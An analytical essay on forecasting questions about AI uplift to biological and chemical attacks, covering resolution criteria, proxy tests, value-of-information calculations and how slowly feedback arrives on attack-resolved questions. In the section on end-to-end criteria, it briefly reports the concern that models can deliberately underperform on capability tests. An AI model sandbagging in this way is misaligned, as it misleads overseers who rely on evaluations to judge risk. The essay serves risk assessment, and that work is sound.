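# The decision value of AI uplift questions that only a biological or chemical attack can settle

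## Why some questions about AI and weapons can be settled only by an attack

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. People give it a probability, and after the deadline anyone can check how well they judged. For some years forecasters and experts have answered such questions about biological and chemical weapons, and lately about the part AI might play in their use. An AI company deciding how tightly to guard a new model, or a government deciding whether to make DNA suppliers screen their customers, would like to know how likely an attack is and how much AI changes the odds.

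One question is whether an AI-assisted attack will kill more than 100,000 people by the end of 2028. Another is whether an AI model will match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by the same date. The attack question concerns the harm people worry about, but it can resolve "yes" only after more than 100,000 people have died. The test question can resolve years earlier and without harming anyone, but experts disagree about how much a test score reveals about attacks.

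The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Respondents estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and when AI would match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected AI to match the team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Nobody can settle the epidemic question before 2028.

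### The terms

*Uplift* is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available tools allow. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express it as a ratio, U, which is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If novices complete a task 30 percent of the time with a chatbot and 20 percent of the time with a search engine alone, U is 1.5. If people succeed only with AI, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for a new capability. U does not show the starting success rate, so a rise from one success in a million to five in a million gives the same U as a rise from 10 percent to 50 percent.

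*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that specify which observable facts settle a question, and how. For a question about a test result, they might name the test, the passing score and the organisation whose published figure settles it.

An *end-to-end criterion* requires success at every step between forming an intention and causing harm. *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, sets such a criterion in its title, since someone must make the weapon, use it and infect people. It is also an *attack-resolved question*, which can resolve "yes" only if a real attack takes place. Its 160 forecasters together gave it a 25 percent chance.

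A *proxy* is a measurable result that stands in for attack capability. The usual example is the Virology Capabilities Test, published by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* explains that the test measures the ability to troubleshoot complex laboratory protocols, a skill that honest researchers need as much as attackers do.

A *leading indicator* is an observable event or measurement that tends to come before an attack and changes its estimated probability. One example would be the arrest of a would-be poisoner who had planned the crime with a chatbot. A test score can also be a leading indicator if forecasters have reason to revise the probability of an attack when the score changes.

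### Why nobody can run the whole test

A better test would cover everything an attacker has to do. Researchers would recruit people at random, give half of them an AI model, and see who managed to build a weapon and release it.

Law and ethics both forbid building and using a weapon to answer these questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that countries that have signed the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions must prevent the development and use of such weapons. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), warns that even studying AI assistance in weapons development, or publishing such a study, might inadvertently violate those treaties or national security laws. Studies can also create information hazards, meaning information that may do harm when shared. A careful account of where novices got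 stuck, and how they got past it, would help someone trying to build a weapon.

One part of the chain would be missing even if the law allowed everything else. Attackers intend to cause harm, and no researcher can assign intent at random. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker into six quantities:

- how many people have each level of training
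- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would try in a given year
- what share would fail because someone caught or stopped them
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

A laboratory trial provides evidence about the share of people who could make the virus. Righetti has to estimate the rest from past cases, comparisons with other kinds of event, and expert judgement.

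Experiments therefore stop at harmless substitutes or single steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, went further than most. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The others had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Unlike attackers, the participants had the equipment provided, could pick the right materials from an inventory list, and did not have to evade the police or release anything.

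Vaccaro and colleagues accept that researchers must use such stand-ins, but warn that performance on a stand-in does not always predict what people do in real settings. They propose first showing that a stand-in predicts results on similar tasks, and only then extending the findings to less similar ones. This is sensible, but no experimenter can check whether the findings extend from the nearest permissible task to the weapon itself.

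A study can cover the whole chain on paper, but even a complete plan leaves open whether anyone could carry it out. Manifold, a site where people trade on their predictions, has a question about such a plan, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*. In the comments, the person responsible for resolving it says they would lean towards "yes" if a laboratory announced that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism.

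Computer security is luckier here, because testers can let a model break into a purpose-built network from start to finish and harm nobody.

### What four published questions require

Published questions vary widely in how much their resolution depends on an attack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) comes close to requiring one. It resolves "yes" if an engineered organism causes widespread disease in people, animals or plants before 1 January 2030. A laboratory accident would also count, so an attack is not strictly necessary, and the criteria do not mention AI. The Initiative's team relies on broad scientific consensus to establish the origin and wants at least two declarations from a list of sources. A credible admission by whoever engineered the pathogen would be enough on its own.

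In early December 2025 the crowd's forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site stood at 7 percent, but that figure is not the probability of an attack. One participant commented that they thought an accidental release was the main danger and a deliberate pandemic weapon the least likely route. In another comment, a participant complained that the question's criteria are far looser than its title, because they treat an international health emergency as equivalent to a pandemic and also count the announcement of a new plant disease outbreak. The same participant noted that, without an admission or other clear evidence, investigators could need months or years to establish where a pathogen came from. Health officials could respond to the outbreak in the meantime, so the answer, once it came, would mostly help against the next outbreak.

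Forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) extend much further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) lists 14 biological questions. Four of them count attacks with biological weapons, at thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, separately for states and non-state actors. All four are attack-resolved, and none is about AI. The median biorisk expert expected two non-state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected one. No government can wait until 2050 to learn which forecast was closer, and the count rises only if someone fails to prevent an attack.

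Some of the tournament's other questions are resolved differently. For laboratory escapes, where the cause of an outbreak may stay uncertain, a panel of experts estimates the likelihood that the pathogen came from a laboratory, and a 30 percent judgement counts as 0.3 of an event. This handles uncertain attribution, but the panel still meets after the deaths. Another panel judges whether particular countries have biological weapons programmes. That question can resolve "yes" without an attack, which could leave time for diplomacy. Two further questions, on malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines, were due to resolve in 2024, but they reveal little about weapons. The organisers kept the questions on catastrophic and extinction-level pathogens out of the main tournament because participants there wrote out and discussed their reasons, which posed an information hazard.

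Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) could be settled without an attack. It opened on 4 December 2024 and depended on whether OpenAI would, by the end of 2025, report a model with a score of "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, measured before the company added safeguards. Under the definition quoted in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a model scores "High" if it lets an expert develop a novel threat, or if it improves assistance so much that anyone with basic training in a relevant field could create a CBRN threat. The AI Digest put the same question to 421 forecasters in a survey, where the median forecast was 30 percent, and resolved it "yes".

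When a company's report settles the question, people can still act. The company has the result before it publishes, and governments and DNA suppliers learn of it without anyone having died. But the company is reporting on its own product, and Epoch AI suspects that the forecasts were low partly because respondents expected OpenAI to underreport. OpenAI also controls the scale it reports against. During 2025 it removed "persuasion" from its list of risk areas, which left the survey's question on persuasion without an answer. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) refers to a category called "Biological and Chemical", where the earlier question had CBRN.

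Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* concerns people with a high-school education and runs until 31 December 2029. Any one of five developments is enough for a "yes":

- One of four named sources, among them the British and American AI safety institutes, states explicitly that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts.
- A peer-reviewed study with government involvement, or an official exercise in which testers play the attacker, demonstrates the effect in people with a high-school education.
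- A peer-reviewed paper in a leading venue gives extensive evidence of uplift to non-experts from at least two models. A paper in a lesser venue also counts if someone replicates it well within two years.
- Investigators or courts conclude that AI materially enabled a CBRN incident, or a foiled attempt, by someone with no scientific or technical education after school.
- New AI regulations or export controls cite the risk from non-experts as a justification.

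Only the criterion about investigators and courts comes close to requiring an attack, and a foiled attempt satisfies it. The market could therefore resolve "yes" early enough to be useful, but that answer would be hard to act on because it might mean either that a court had convicted a poisoner or that a regulator had expressed concern in a preamble. The criterion about regulation is a particular problem for policymakers, because the decision the question was supposed to inform could itself resolve it. The market stood at 70 percent, with very few traders. This does not contradict the 7 percent on the RAND question, because the two sets of criteria have almost nothing in common.

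### The case for end-to-end criteria

Criteria this loose help explain why some people want a question about the harm itself. They mainly argue that such a question needs no inference from a test to the world. Righetti writes that what biological test results mean for "actual societal risk remains unclear", and needs all six quantities, most of them uncertain, to turn a laboratory result into an estimate of deaths. An end-to-end criterion avoids this conversion because, if the attack happens, the attacker must have had the intent, found the materials, made the weapon work and got past any defences. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise describes assessing overall risk, as opposed to tools and capabilities in isolation, as an unsolved challenge.

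Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance at one step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to only about 6 percent. If AI instead raises every step to 60 percent, the overall chance is about 8 percent. An evaluator who tested only the improved step would overrate the danger in the first case, and one who tested any single step would underrate it in the second. If one step remains impossible for the novice, success at the other four causes no epidemic. An end-to-end criterion measures the combined chance of success, whichever steps AI improved.

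Test results can also be manipulated. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform on tests, and that developers can pass off ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. A company has some control over which tests it runs and how it describes the results, but it has no such control over an epidemic.

These are good arguments, but they remove the inference in only one direction. Uplift is the difference between what a person did with AI and what the same person could have done without it, and a real attack has no control group. Investigators might recover every conversation the attacker had with a chatbot and still be unable to tell whether a search engine would have served as well. The RAND question and the tournament's weapon questions avoid this problem by leaving AI out. Manifold's question relies on investigators and courts to decide whether AI "materially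 enabled" the attempt. Any question about an attack in which AI helped requires a similar judgment, so it can be answered only after an attack has happened and someone has made a finding about the attacker's tools.

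## How to calculate what a forecast is worth to a decision

A health minister could use today's probability for a question that only an attack can settle, even though the question won't resolve until an attack happens or the deadline passes. The probability and the resolution are separate pieces of information, and a decision-maker may find only one of them useful.

A forecast is useful if it changes what someone does for the better. An official who would fund a safeguard with or without the forecast gains nothing from it, however accurate it is. The question's resolution is harder to value, because the official has to judge its worth before anyone knows the answer. Decision theorists have a standard way of doing this.

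### The value-of-information formula

In the 1960s Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied statistical decision theory*, popularised a method for pricing a sample before anyone collects it. Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in everyday sampling problems, where a manager has to decide whether more data would be worth the expense. Ronald Howard, an engineer, developed the idea further later in the decade. The value of a signal is the expected payoff of the best action after the signal, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it:

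Value = E[ max over actions of E(payoff | action, signal) ] − max over actions of E(payoff | action)

A signal can be anything the person might observe, such as a test result, an arrest or the resolution of a forecasting question. The first term is the average payoff of taking the best action after each possible signal, weighted by how likely each signal is. The second term is the payoff of choosing one action now and sticking to it.

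This value is never negative, because the person can always ignore the signal. It is zero whenever the same action is best after every possible signal, even if the signal changes what the person believes.

In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, Washburn describes planners of an air campaign who had to choose among plans suited to good, marginal or bad weather. They scored each plan by the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. Without a forecast, the best plan had an expected score of 119.4 points. Matching the plan to an imperfect forecast raised the expected score to 139.7, so the forecast was worth 20.3 points.

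Health economists use the same formula to decide whether to approve a drug now or wait for more data, and their evidence also comes from deaths. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) considers cancer drugs that are expected to extend life. Between 2011 and 2022, NICE, which appraises new treatments in the United Kingdom, assessed 229 cancer drugs. For 158 of them, it relied on trials in which fewer than half of the participants had died, so the drug's effect on survival was still uncertain. To value a longer trial, an analyst simulates many sets of possible results, finds the best decision for each, averages the payoffs, and subtracts the payoff of deciding today.

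Vervaart adds that the value shrinks with delay. Patients cannot benefit from the results if they are treated before the results arrive or during the following months, while officials analyse the data, negotiate a price and rewrite the clinical guidelines.

A signal can prevent harm from an attack only if the harm occurs after the signal has arrived and people have had time to act. Suppose a decision matters for T years, the signal arrives after t years, and a safeguard takes d years to install. The signal can then improve T − t − d of those years, or none if that number is negative. To help against any single attack, the signal has to arrive more than d years before it.

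### An illustrative safeguard

In this example, a government is considering a safeguard and wants to minimise expected cost. The two attack probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, which a later section discusses, and the other figures are invented.

- An attack would cost $1 trillion.
- The annual probability of an attack is 0.3 percent without a dangerous AI capability and 1.5 percent with it.
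- There is a 20 percent chance that the capability exists.
- The safeguard costs $5 billion a year and removes two thirds of the risk.

If the capability exists, the expected damage is 1.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $15 billion a year. The safeguard cuts this to $5 billion but itself costs $5 billion, for a total of $10 billion. If the government does not know whether the capability exists, the annual risk is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 percent. The table gives the expected yearly cost in billions of dollars.

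| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Capability present | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Government does not know | 5.4 | 6.8 |

A government that cannot find out whether the capability exists should do without the safeguard and accept an expected cost of $5.4 billion. With an indicator that is always correct, the government would get a negative result four times in five and still do without the safeguard. It would get a positive result one time in five, install the safeguard and save $5 billion. The indicator is therefore worth 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion a year, which is the most that any test of this capability can be worth.

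Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose an indicator has 80 percent sensitivity, meaning it is positive in 80 percent of cases where the capability exists, and 80 percent specificity, meaning it is negative in 80 percent of cases where the capability does not exist. It will be positive 32 percent of the time, and half of those positives will be false alarms. After a positive result, the attack risk is 0.9 percent, so the safeguard prevents $6 billion of expected damage at a cost of $5 billion. This $1 billion net gain occurs 32 percent of the time, so the indicator is worth $0.32 billion a year.

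An indicator with 70 percent sensitivity and specificity is worth nothing to this decision. A positive result raises the probability of the capability from 20 to 36.8 percent, but the safeguard pays for itself only above 37.5 percent, so the government should do without it whatever the result. Adopting the safeguard after every positive result would lose about $20 million a year. The indicator breaks even when sensitivity and specificity are both 70.6 percent, and each percentage point above that in both adds $34 million a year.

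False alarms do more damage here than missed cases because the capability probably does not exist. An extra percentage point of specificity is worth $24 million a year, compared with only $10 million for sensitivity. An indicator with 70 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity is worth $0.46 billion. Reversing the two percentages lowers its value to $0.18 billion.

The values of separate indicators also do not add up. Two 70 percent indicators with independent errors are each worthless alone, but together they are worth about $0.27 billion a year. When both are positive, the probability of the capability reaches 58 percent, which justifies the safeguard. Two tests of the same laboratory skill would probably make many of the same mistakes, and would then be worth less.

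An indicator's value depends as much on the safeguard's price as on the indicator's accuracy. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the government should install it without waiting for a test, since it prevents $2 billion of expected damage even when the capability is absent. If it cost $12 billion, the government should never install it. Even a perfect indicator has value only when the price is between $2 billion and $10 billion, and its value peaks at $1.28 billion when the safeguard costs $3.6 billion.

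The value of an indicator also depends on who is deciding. A company that would bear only a tenth of the damage would save only $1 billion a year by paying $5 billion, so it wouldn't pay even if it knew that the capability existed. The perfect indicator is therefore worth $1 billion a year to the government but nothing to the company, unless a law or its customers make it care about the rest of the damage.

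#### The attack-resolved question

Now suppose the only signal is how the question "Will there be an attack this year?" resolves. That signal is worth nothing for preventing the first attack. A "yes" comes only with the attack, too late for the safeguard to prevent it. If the year ends without an attack, the probability that the capability exists falls only from 20 to 19.8 percent, which doesn't change any decision.

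Timing alone explains this. If an oracle could reveal on 1 January whether an attack was coming, and the government could switch on a safeguard at once, the government would pay for the safeguard only in the 0.54 percent of years when an attack was coming. It would avoid an expected $667 billion of damage each time. The oracle would therefore be worth about $3.6 billion a year, more than three times as much as the perfect capability indicator.

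The current probability on the same question may still be useful well before the question resolves. The safeguard pays for itself when the annual risk is above 0.75 percent, so an official who had guessed 1 percent would buy it. If good forecasters then put the risk at 0.54 percent, the official could cancel the purchase and save an expected $1.4 billion a year. A forecast above 0.75 percent could also persuade an official who had guessed too low to buy the safeguard. Both benefits depend on the forecast being more accurate than the guess, which is hard to check when attacks are so rare.

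### What delay costs

Suppose the government is making a five-year plan and the safeguard takes one year to install. The government pays the $5 billion a year only while the safeguard is running. The capability either exists for all five years or not at all, and a dollar in year five counts the same as a dollar today.

A perfect indicator that resolves at once lets the government install the safeguard in the first year and run it for the other four, so it is worth 4 × $1 billion = $4 billion. If the same indicator resolves after two years, installation takes up the third year and only two protected years remain, so it is worth $2 billion. A delay of 40 percent of the period halves the value because installation takes a year whenever it starts. An answer after four years would be worth nothing, because installation would take up the only year left.

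These figures overstate the value of a late answer. If the government also had to pay $5 billion during the installation year, an immediate indicator would be worth $3 billion and one that arrived after two years would be worth $1 billion.

A question writer can often choose between a less accurate answer now and a more accurate one later. In this example, an immediate indicator with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity is worth $1.28 billion over the five years, less than the perfect indicator that arrives two years late. The two are equally valuable if the immediate indicator's sensitivity and specificity are both 85.3 percent, and above that the government should prefer the immediate one.

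The planning period also affects the comparison. Vervaart reports that health economists have used periods of 5 to 15 years, and recommends testing how much the choice matters, since new treatments can make an old decision irrelevant. AI models change faster than most cancer drugs, so a shorter period may be appropriate. Over three years, the immediate perfect indicator would be worth $2 billion and the delayed one nothing.

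Waiting for better evidence can still be worthwhile. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, imagine a new drug with a 65 percent chance of curing a patient, against 55 percent for the existing treatment. Both figures are uncertain, and a further trial would take two years to report. Patients would lose 127.4 years of good health if the drug were held back during the trial. But the trial would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong treatment, which is worth 435.5 years across the 5,000 patients treated afterwards, so waiting gives a net gain of about 308 years.

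Krebs and colleagues count ten years of benefit after the trial reports its results. If the drug had a useful life of ten years from today, as Vervaart's method would suggest, only about 4,000 patients would benefit and the gain would fall to about 221 years, but waiting would still be the better choice.

Instead of waiting, the government could act now and review the decision when the results come in, as health agencies sometimes do when they approve a treatment while research continues. In the five-year example, it could start installing the safeguard immediately and remove it if the indicator turned out negative after two years. This would gain an expected $1.6 billion, less than the $2 billion from waiting. But if the probability of the capability were above 23 percent instead of 20 percent, acting first would be better. That threshold is well below the 37.5 percent that would justify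 a permanent safeguard, because the indicator's result limits how long a mistake can last. The argument works only if the government can reverse the decision. Vervaart notes that agencies may do better to wait when reversal would be difficult or early costs can't be recovered.

If the government could prepare the safeguard during the first two years and switch it on the day the answer arrived, it would gain a third protected year. In the example, it would be worth spending up to $1 billion on that preparation.

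### Informational value

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a different way to rate questions, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The measure is also called "value of information", but it measures how far the answer to one question should reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about another, and it doesn't include actions or payoffs.

They call the question that people ultimately care about U, and a possible indicator c. A forecaster gives the probability of U, the probability of c, and the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c does not happen follows from these. The measure then uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of expressing how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new probability p from an old probability q is:

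KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The forecaster does not yet know whether c will happen, so the measure averages over both answers:

Informational value = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

The result is how much the forecaster should expect their logarithmic score on U to improve. The logarithmic score rewards forecasts for giving high probabilities to what actually happens. *The promise of conditional forecasting*, an essay on the same method, calls this expected improvement mutual information. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that it is zero when c has no bearing on U.

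Forecasters who are nearly certain about U have little left to learn, so their raw scores are always tiny. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by the largest possible score, which belongs to a signal that reveals U itself. This maximum is the entropy of U:

Maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The percentage of the maximum is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the indicator should remove.

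In the safeguard example, U is an attack this year and has a probability of 0.54 percent, so the maximum is 0.0336. If the perfect indicator is positive, the probability of an attack rises to 1.5 percent, a divergence of 0.00577. If it is negative, the probability falls to 0.3 percent, a divergence of 0.00064. The average of the two divergences, weighted by 20 and 80 percent, is 0.00167, about 5 percent of the maximum. The attack question scores 100 percent because its answer settles whether an attack happened.

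| Signal | Decision value per year | Percentage of maximum informational value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect capability indicator | $1 billion | 5.0% |
| Indicator with 80% sensitivity and specificity | $0.32 billion | 1.6% |
| Indicator with 70% sensitivity and specificity | $0 | 0.7% |
| Attack question, answered by the attack | $0 (first attack) | 100% |
| Attack question, answered by an oracle on 1 January | $3.6 billion | 100% |

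Ranking by decision value swaps the positions of the perfect indicator and the attack question. The last two rows have the same score, although one signal is worth $3.6 billion a year and the other nothing, because the measure doesn't account for when an answer arrives or which actions are available. The perfect indicator would still score 5 percent if the safeguard cost $12 billion a year, which is too expensive for anyone to ever justify installing it.

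In practice nobody would propose U as an indicator of itself. *The promise of conditional forecasting* says that organisers must ban indicators whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. That ban removes the most obvious case, but a question about a slightly smaller version of the same disaster may share no criteria with U and still score very well, mostly because it resolves so late in the events leading to the disaster.

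### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues built the measure to compare questions about human extinction from AI. A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading to an outcome, with a probability at each branch. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then suggested events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would greatly change that estimate if they happened. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

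A team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers chose a shortlist using these quick judgements and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The researchers ended up with scores for 13 of the new questions and for ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

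Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). This is good evidence that asking people what would change their minds produces more informative questions than picking popular ones, at least for these eight forecasters. It is much weaker evidence about which individual question is best, because no two questions in the same group differed by a statistically significant amount.

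The superforecasters' top question scored 6.34 percent of the maximum. It resolves "yes" if, by 2050, AI systems cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and a panel of experts then finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. On average, the forecasters gave this a 6 percent chance and thought it would multiply the risk of extinction by 23. One respondent with a strong opinion substantially raised the average.

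A single forecaster also raised the score of the runner-up, which was 3.55 percent. That question concerns AI systems that shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other parts of ordinary life. The forecaster thought this had a 0.5 percent chance of happening by 2030, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. For that forecaster, the question scored 25 percent of the maximum. None of the other seven expected the event to change their estimate nearly as much.

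One question in the study bears directly on biological weapons, and it scored 1.37 percent. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, at least 60 percent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists agree that, within 70 years, someone could intentionally create a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction, and at least 30 percent agree that producing it would probably cost less than $5 million. The superforecasters gave a "yes" a 39 percent chance and thought it would nearly double the risk of extinction from AI. Their views varied less on this question than on the higher-scoring ones, and it ranked first among the 2030 questions after an adjustment for each person's tendency to give high or low scores.

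The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI. Each expert rated only some of the questions, and the five who rated the pathogen question gave it an average of 0.18 percent, close to the bottom of their ranking. With so few people in either group, it is hard to know whether experts and superforecasters really disagree about the question.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used the same measure with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. At least half of the participants in each camp had a question resolving by 2030 that was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as an oracle's answer. The paper gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent. A crucial event with a 20 percent chance would raise this to 3.37 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.41 percent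 if it did not. A question about that event would score about 9.5 percent of the maximum. By this standard, the perfect indicator's score of 5 percent in the safeguard example is respectable, and 1.37 percent is modest but not negligible.

### Why a high score may not help anyone decide

The question about a million deaths scored more than four times as high as the pathogen question. A "yes" might still leave decades to prevent extinction by 2100, but it would come too late to prevent the million deaths. The second condition of the million-deaths question also requires that the world has already responded and failed. The pathogen question could resolve "yes" by 2030 without anyone having died, while governments still had time to screen DNA orders or restrict dangerous research. Its decision value could easily be higher, but the study did not collect the information needed to find out.

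To calculate decision value, the researchers would have needed to know who might act on each answer, what that person could do, how much it would cost, and how long it would take. They asked only for probabilities. This was reasonable because they wanted to learn what would change people's minds about AI risk, and it let them compare questions without first agreeing on a policy. McCaslin and colleagues go further and suggest that higher-scoring questions are probably also more useful for future decisions. That may well be true among questions that resolve at about the same time and bear on the same choice, but the safeguard example shows that it can be badly wrong for other questions.

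Washburn has a simpler example of the same problem. A soldier sees a tank and has to decide whether to fire. The tank has a 90 percent chance of belonging to the enemy, and its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whose tank it is would remove 0.469 bits of uncertainty, while learning whether the serial number is odd would remove a full bit, but the soldier needs to know whose tank it is. Informational value reduces this problem by counting only uncertainty about U, so an irrelevant serial number would score zero. But learning more about U helps only someone who can still act on it.

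People may also react to the indicator, which complicates the conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot" such as AI shutting people out of ordinary life, when such an event might frighten governments into reducing the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this event to provoke much response. In the institute's other study, participants who were worried about AI did expect the risk to fall after a series of warning shots that killed many people, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

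An indicator's score can understate its value when forecasters expect the government to act on the result. Suppose forecasters in the safeguard example know that the government will install the safeguard, in time to protect the whole year, if the perfect indicator is positive. They should then put the risk of an attack after a positive result at 0.5 percent, not 1.5 percent, since the safeguard removes two thirds of it. After a negative result the risk is still 0.3 percent. These two risks are so close that the indicator's score drops from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent, even though the indicator is still worth $1 billion a year. Researchers can avoid this by asking for two probabilities after each result, one with the safeguard and one without, both of which the value-of-information formula requires.

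## What is lost, and what is kept, when the answer comes with the attack

People normally use forecasting questions to learn whose judgement to trust. As more questions are settled, skilled forecasters outperform those who were just lucky early on. Questions that only an attack can settle provide very little of this feedback, and even after an attack, people may still disagree about what it showed.

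### Quiet years are weak evidence

Suppose two forecasters disagree about the risk of an attack, one putting it at 0.3 percent a year and the other at 1.5 percent. These figures are borrowed from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if AI had matched the top virology team.

An observer can compare the two forecasters with Bayes' rule. After each year, the observer multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. One forecaster gave a quiet year a probability of 99.7 percent and the other gave it 98.5 percent, so each quiet year favours the lower figure by a factor of:

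0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

An observer who had no preference at the start would be only 53 percent confident in the lower figure after ten quiet years. To reach odds of 20 to 1, or about 95 percent confidence, the observer would need:

ln 20 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247 quiet years

While no epidemic occurs, the time needed to tell two forecasts apart depends on the gap between them in percentage points, and hardly at all on their ratio. Righetti estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker is currently 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, but it would still take about 216 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the bottom figure over the top one by 20 to 1.

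An attack would favour the 1.5 percent forecaster by a factor of five, enough to cancel the evidence from about 133 quiet years. But even if 1.5 percent is the right figure, there is a 47 percent chance of no attack in 50 years, and the forecaster who was wrong would then have the better record.

A single ordinary forecasting question is not much more informative than the attack question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that each question yields only a yes or no, so it takes many of them to tell a good 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one (about 140, by the method above). Tournament organizers can ask 140 questions in a few months, whereas the attack question produces one answer a year. For those yearly answers to be combined, the risk would also have to stay the same for centuries.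 AI models change within months, so the absence of an attack in 2027 would be poor evidence about 2030.

### Accuracy earns almost nothing

Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with money or status, but they can't do so until the answer is known. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, dealt with this by promising prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and, in some cases, by also rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

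Even a prompt payment would barely reward accuracy about rare events. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives a version in which 0 is the best score and 2 is the worst. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 for a perfect score on the attack question, nothing for the worst score, and a proportional amount in between. If the true risk is 1.5 percent, a forecaster who carelessly answers 0.3 percent earns, on average, about 14 cents less than one who answers 1.5 percent. Someone who writes zero without reading the question earns about 23 cents less.

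Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic scoring over the Brier score because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. Under the Brier score, the penalty for answering 60 percent when the true probability is 70 percent is about 69 times the penalty for answering 0.3 percent when the true probability is 1.5 percent. Under the logarithmic score, it is less than twice as large. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset.

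This fixes the sensitivity but not the timing. If the true risk is 1.5 percent a year, the careless forecaster still scores better in 98.5 percent of years. The careful one scores better only after an attack has killed more than 100,000 people, and by then the prize may not matter much.

There is some evidence that slow feedback affects how people forecast. In Tetlock's early geopolitical tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among specialists with strong theories who were making five-year forecasts in their own fields. Tetlock proposed that the delay weakened their sense of accountability, so they relied more on theory and less on data.

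### One attack may not show what AI contributed

If an attacker used a chatbot, investigators would have no control group to show whether the attack would have failed without it. Their answer would depend partly on what they believed beforehand.

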